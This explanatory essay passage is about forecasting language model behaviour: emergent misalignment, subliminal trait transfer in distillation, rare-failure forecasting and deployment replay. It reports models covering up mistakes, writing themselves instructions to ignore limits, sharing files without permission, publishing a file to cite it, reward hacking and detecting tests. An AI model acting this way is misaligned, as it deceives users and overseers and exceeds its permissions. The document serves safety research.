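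In *inoculation prompting*, developers use the same idea deliberately. During training they add an instruction that would explain the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they remove it afterwards. The model learns to misbehave when that instruction is present and mostly behaves well without it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that quite different instructions could also bring the misbehaviour back, including one that called the model a direct and honest assistant.

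Another of their test instructions combines, almost word for word, two of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts. The ordinary GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers with it, but the version trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction gave many. The experiment used test questions rather than posts on X, and nothing suggests that xAI trained Grok on insecure code. Still, the experiment shows that an engineer cannot tell whether such an instruction is safe without knowing which weights will process it.

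Two other attempts to prevent misalignment failed. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding text about well-behaved AI to a model's original training data made it behave better at first, but did not protect it against later fine-tuning on bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt had found that the misaligned persona was a real cause of misalignment, but they mispredicted the effect of suppressing it. When they pushed a model away from that persona while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

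### A trait that passed through lists of numbers

In the insecure-code experiments, someone who read the training data could at least see that something was wrong with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which the data look entirely innocent. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise the experiment:

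1. The researchers give a language model, the "teacher", a system prompt that makes it favour owls.
2. The teacher writes lists of numbers. The researchers filter these to remove anything that refers to owls.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the "student", on the lists. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher but never receives the prompt about owls.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it picks the owl more often than before.

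The same method can pass on worse traits. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that gave malicious responses. A student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time. This matters outside the laboratory because developers often train a new model on the output of an older one, a practice called *distillation*.

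A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on numbers can pass a liking for owls from a teacher model to a student model. In both models, the number output is a + b, the liking for owls is b, and both weights start at zero. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes it like owls and also raises its number output to 1. The student then learns to copy the teacher's number output. Increasing a and increasing b help equally, so training raises both by the same amount until a = b = 0.5. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, though its training included nothing about owls.

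Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student for one sufficiently small step on anything the teacher has written moves its weights towards the teacher's. Real training takes many larger steps, so the theorem gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't show how strong it will be.

The toy model also shows why the shared start matters. Suppose a different student's number output is still a + b, but its liking for owls depends on a third weight, c. Copying the teacher's numbers then leaves c at zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that subliminal learning does not occur when the teacher and student start from different models. Liu and colleagues found that it was much weaker across models, but they cite other work in which traits passed between model families through records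 of software agents' actions. A different starting model therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it.

Suppose the owl prompt makes the teacher write 587 in 1.1% of its lists instead of 1.0%. No reader would notice the difference, and 587 has nothing to do with owls. Liu and colleagues measured how such small differences add up. For each list, they calculated how much more probable the prompt about the trait made it. This measure correlated only weakly with a single list's effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). They then sorted the lists into ten groups by the same measure and trained a separate student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average and the change in its student was between 0.77 and 0.85.

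Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard checks of training data would miss the signal. An auditor could read every list in the data and correctly find nothing wrong.

She can learn more from the weights. Egan and colleagues had one teacher produce data for several unrelated tasks and fine-tuned a separate copy of the starting model on each set. Each copy learns a different task, but the teacher's trait changes the weights in nearly the same way every time. By looking for the most consistent change, they could find the trait without knowing in advance what it was. They tested the method on preferences for animals in a fairly small model. When they exaggerated the change, the model began to mention the animal in conversations about other things. The method always finds some change, so a person still has to work out whether it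 is a harmful trait or a skill that all the tasks share.

Liu and colleagues instead limited how far the weights could move towards a trait during training, which cut the student's misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. But developers can use this defence only if they already know which trait to look for.

### Whether the effects remain unpredictable

Before 2025, hardly anyone would have guessed that training a chatbot on insecure code could lead it to praise Nazis. Today, a developer who plans to fine-tune a model on careless medical advice knows that broad misalignment is possible and can test for it. She will find it much harder to predict whether it will happen to her model with her data.

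Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can predict such changes before training begins. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each combination, a forecaster gave the probability that the misbehaviour would clearly increase. When the researchers simply asked leading language models for forecasts, even the best model ranked a case in which misbehaviour increased above one in which it did not only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning did slightly worse than guessing.

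The researchers' own method ranked such pairs correctly 80% of the time. A language model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. The researchers tested the formula on stronger models and different data from those used to fit it, so it was predicting new results. Still, when half the test cases were misbehaviour, about three in ten forecasts were wrong. The researchers also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and used only 1,000 training examples at a time. When they used the forecasts to remove bad examples from a real set of conversations, the resulting model did better on the multiple-choice questions but not clearly better in open conversation.

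Measurements inside a model may help engineers detect or predict these changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the usual tests still found no misalignment. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the activity inside a model before fine-tuning can predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt devised a measurement that correctly ranked four sets of training data by how much misalignment they caused. That is encouraging, but a random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four items correctly.

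Chen and colleagues' method would probably not work for subliminal learning, because it relies on a language model that reads the data, and the data show no sign of the trait. But subliminal learning is easier to predict in one way, because a developer doesn't need to study the numbers. If she knows that the teacher has a bad trait and that the student starts from the same weights, she can expect the student to pick up some of the trait and choose a different teacher. However, she has to know about the trait first, and a teacher with conditional misalignment could pass all her usual tests.

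## Forecasting what a language model will do before it is released

Forecasting how fine-tuning will change a model is hard partly because nobody can test the changed model yet. A developer can test a finished model, but she still has to judge from a limited number of tests how it will behave with millions of users. She may want to know whether it will repeat an answer it gave in a test and how often it will do something rare and harmful. When she plans the next model, she will also want to know what it will be able to do.

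### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Chatbots' answers normally vary by design, because the software draws each *token*, or piece of text, at random according to the probabilities that the model gives. Developers can instead make the software always take the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, although the weights are fixed and the software no longer picks tokens at random.

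*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines, traces this to the way computers round sums, which also caused trouble for proofs about neural networks. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

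Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that which part of a chip finishes first is not the main reason the order of additions varies. When it ran the same large multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit. Many engineers think this timing is the reason because the chips that run language models do many additions at once.

The main reason is that a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can do a whole sum for one request, but a small batch would leave some parts idle. The software then splits each sum among several parts and adds up their results, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

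The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers. But a user controls only her own request. As with the two cash machines and the joint account, whether the system is deterministic depends on whether we count only her request as the input or the whole set.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with random sampling switched off. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks only when two are almost equally probable, but this is likely to happen somewhere in a long answer, and everything after that point may be different.

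The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, if it has to split a sum of 1,000 numbers, it always uses pieces of 256 (with 232 left over), however many parts of the chip are free. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same. The new version was slower in a test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests, although the company had made little effort to optimise it.

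This makes answers repeatable on one setup, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can change a model's answers. The problem is worse in models that reason at length before they answer, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning and whether the final answer is correct.

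When a model's answers are repeatable, an engineer can rerun a prompt to help explain a failure, but this does not let her predict how the model will answer a prompt she has not tried. Most chatbots also use random sampling, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer in a test may produce a harmful one later.

### Why tests miss rare behaviour

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If people then use the model a billion times, they will get about 1,000 of them. By the 3/T rule, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that the rate is probably no more than three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 dangerous answers.

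A developer could run more tests, but testing at the scale of real use would be very expensive. Most developers also search for prompts that make the model misbehave. This helps them learn what the model can be made to do, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will do it, because the prompts they find may be so strange that no user would write them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close a model came to failing a test that it passed. When random sampling is on, a prompt has some probability of producing a dangerous answer, even if the tester sees a refusal. They call this the prompt's *elicitation probability*. A tester can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times. For a specific answer, she can calculate it from the probability that the model assigns to each token.

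The most dangerous prompts matter most, so the researchers studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. They found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = c / nᵏ

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, in which c is 16 and k is about 0.3 (with logarithms to base 10).

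| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | How the tester knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent in the most effective prompt's success rate halves: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁰·⁵. If the tester had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once, she would quite likely have seen no dangerous answers. But she can forecast that one of 100,000 users will probably find a prompt that gets a dangerous answer about a third of the time.

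The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns, and the researchers assumed the one that leads to this formula. Their results suggest that the formula often fits, but it is not guaranteed to fit a particular model and behaviour.

A model can also be risky when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a dangerous answer. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues also use their forecasts to estimate this total risk.

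### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get instructions for making it. They measured how likely each prompt was to get a particular harmful answer from several of Anthropic's Claude models. They then used a small sample of the prompts to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger sample.

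Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main comparison, which covered a range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Many of these probabilities were tiny, and a developer may not care whether a risk is one in a billion or one in 50 billion, but she would care a great deal about a fiftyfold error near the level of risk at which she would cancel a release.

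The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of concentrating on the riskiest, did so 72% of the time.

The researchers also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain more power or to avoid being switched off. In some tests, no system prompt made the bad option more likely than the good one. In those tests, forecasts of the highest probability in the larger sample were fairly accurate, with an average error of 14 percentage points. However, a model may behave differently when it has to act instead of choosing between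 two options.

In all these experiments, the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and both sets of prompts came from the same source. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The tester must also decide beforehand which behaviour to measure. If she were testing the model trained on poisonous fish recipes and none of her prompts mentioned fish, she would learn nothing useful about it from her ten riskiest prompts.

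### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use, and OpenAI has now done this on a large scale. It announced the approach in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The details are in a paper by its researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

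1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, after removing details that could identify the user. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model check each reply for a list of known kinds. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast.
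5. After the release, check real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Developers' usual tests consist largely of prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, so the results are a poor guide to how often trouble will occur. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The new model identified replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did conversations in real use, and far less often than it did the usual tests.

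The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about what the model had done with its tools. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, though they had made one change to the method after the model's release.

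Replaying conversations worked best when behaviour changed a lot. In the 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within two to five times the real rate.

Replaying conversations did not clearly beat the much simpler forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of misbehaviour changed a lot. That is encouraging, but a developer cannot know before the release which cases those will be, and that is much of what she is trying to forecast.

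The largest error was for a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test setup and the real service. Tools are especially hard to imitate because their results can depend on things outside the conversation, such as a web page's content that day. The researchers calculate that with a perfect imitation of the service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

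Calculator hacking, an earlier version of this problem, was new in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed conversations through that model, the search in the third step found it. So OpenAI could have discovered the behaviour before release, though a new problem is easier to recognise when one already knows it exists. The approach also measures misbehaviour directly, whereas the A/B test that OpenAI relied on for its flattering version of GPT-4o mainly measured whether users approved.

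The method is much weaker for very rare behaviour. The researchers aimed to detect any new kind of misalignment that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 replies. A one-in-a-million fault would appear only about once in all the conversations they studied. A developer could combine the two approaches by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from the highest ones, but would have to run each conversation many times.

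Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's figures, because the conversations are private and another OpenAI model did the grading. The researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still useful forecasts. An independent auditor could therefore make similar forecasts if the developer gave her access to the new model before release.

### Failures that OpenAI found in its own models

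Most of this work covered a single reply in an ordinary chat. A software agent that works on a task for hours has many more chances to do something unwanted, and each of its actions changes the situation for the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of such a model had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

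On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it would regularly publish cases of misalignment, starting with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the previous six months. The company had found them during training or testing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour and vows to track it* (2026). The cases generally involved models that covered up mistakes or missing data, wrote themselves instructions to ignore their usual limits, or shared files without permission. In one case, an agent worked out an answer with code, then put a file on the public internet so that it would have a source to cite.

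Other developers can learn from the reports what to look for, and both forecasting methods depend on knowing this. The reports do not help much with estimating rates. Varghese, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, writes that the company described them as individual cases, not as evidence of how often its models are misaligned.

It is also debatable how unexpected the behaviour was. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who runs the company Gray Swan AI, told the Associated Press that it made sense to him. If a model's objective is to be evaluated well and it has taken a shortcut, hiding the shortcut serves that objective. An expert could therefore have predicted the general kind of behaviour from how developers train models, though hardly anyone would have predicted that an agent would publish a file to cite it.

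### Scaling laws

Developers cannot test a model's abilities before they train it, but they can forecast one number quite well, its *training loss*. This measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 20% after "The capital of France is", its loss on that token is 1.61. At 80%, the loss is 0.22.

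Since about 2020, researchers have found that the average loss over a large amount of text falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power. Such a curve is called a *scaling law*, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computing power used in training and E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Developers estimate E, A and α by training a series of small models. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is 1.00 for a small model and falls by 10% each time computing power grows tenfold. A model trained with a thousand times as much would then have an avoidable loss of about 0.73. The developer can calculate this before she spends any money on training it.

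Engineers cannot tell from a language model's loss what the model will be able to do. A drop from 0.81 to 0.73 means that the model predicts text better, but the improvement could come from better spelling, more facts about France or an improved ability to find security holes in software.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues accepted that larger models improve predictably on many tasks but pointed to others on which they do not. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Their definition compares one model with another, whereas the usual definition in safety engineering concerns how the parts of a system interact.

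Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its success rate is p¹⁰. The table also shows the result for a 100-token answer.

| Chance of getting each token right | Ten-token answer | Hundred-token answer |
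| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | Almost 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the success rate on ten-token answers reaches only 11%, but it then climbs to 60% as accuracy rises to 0.95. A researcher who gave the weakest model 100 questions would probably see no correct answers and conclude that it lacked the ability. If she had counted correct tokens instead, she would have seen steady progress from one model to the next. Jones and colleagues use the same idea when they replace a pass-or-fail result with an elicitation probability.

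This explains well how a gradual improvement can look sudden, but the jump in usefulness is still real because users usually need the whole answer. A ten-character password with nine correct characters does not work. To forecast the jump, a developer needs to know how accuracy per token will improve on that particular task, which she cannot learn from the loss on all text. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but in a mathematical proof, one wrong step early on may spoil everything after it.

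Smoother scoring removes some sudden jumps in ability but not others, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate. One reason is that training starts from random weights, and whether a model of a given size learns a task can depend on those weights. Suppose a developer trains ten medium-sized models, and three master a task while the other seven cannot do it at all. At a larger size, seven of ten master it. The average score rises smoothly from 30% to 70%, even though each model either masters the task or cannot do it at all. A developer who can afford to train only one large model may know the odds and still not know whether that model will learn the task.

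### Steady averages and sudden jumps in 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of AI capability. Using data up to December 2025, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model in September 2026 would score about 166. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that month, scored 167.

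That forecast is impressive for such a simple method, but Epoch also found that the index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. A forecast made by extending the line in early 2024 would have been much too low, and another change in the trend could make new forecasts too low or too high.

Results on individual tests have been far less steady. ARC-AGI-3 places AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the beginning of September. These scores come from the standard setup the foundation uses to compare models fairly. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

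Nobody could have worked out from a score of 0.5% whether success was six months or six years away. The models may have been improving steadily in ways the score did not show, as Schaeffer and colleagues would suspect. But the later models differed from the earlier ones in training as well as size, so the jump is not a clean test of Wei and colleagues' claim.

The index is steadier partly because it averages results from different tests. Models improve suddenly on these tests at different times, so the jumps partly even out. This makes the index useful for judging how quickly the whole field is progressing. It is much less useful for predicting whether a developer's next model will be able to break into computer networks, because two models with the same score can have quite different abilities.

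### Making predictability a design goal

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou and colleagues propose that developers treat predictability as a goal in its own right, closely related to safety and explainability but distinct from both. For instance, a system that gave the same harmful advice every time could be easy to predict but still dangerous.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two chatbots and has tested each on 1,000 customers' questions. The first gets 900 right, and its mistakes are scattered among all kinds of questions. The second gets only 850 right, but all its mistakes are among the 200 questions about foreign currency. The bank can send every question about foreign currency to its staff and let the second chatbot answer the rest, since it got the other 800 right in the test. With the first chatbot, the bank would have to check every answer to find the 100 mistakes.

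Real mistakes rarely follow such a simple pattern, so Zhou and colleagues want to use machine learning to find the patterns. Developers could use the large collections of test results and human ratings they already have to train a second model that estimates how likely the first model's answer to each new question is to be valid. The bank could then pass a question to its staff whenever the estimate was too low.

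In 2023 they described the field as vastly underexplored, and their paper is more a research programme than evidence that the approach works. The second model also learns from past data, so if the bank starts to offer mortgages, that model may have no record of how the chatbot handles questions about them. Its estimates could then be wrong where the bank needs them most.
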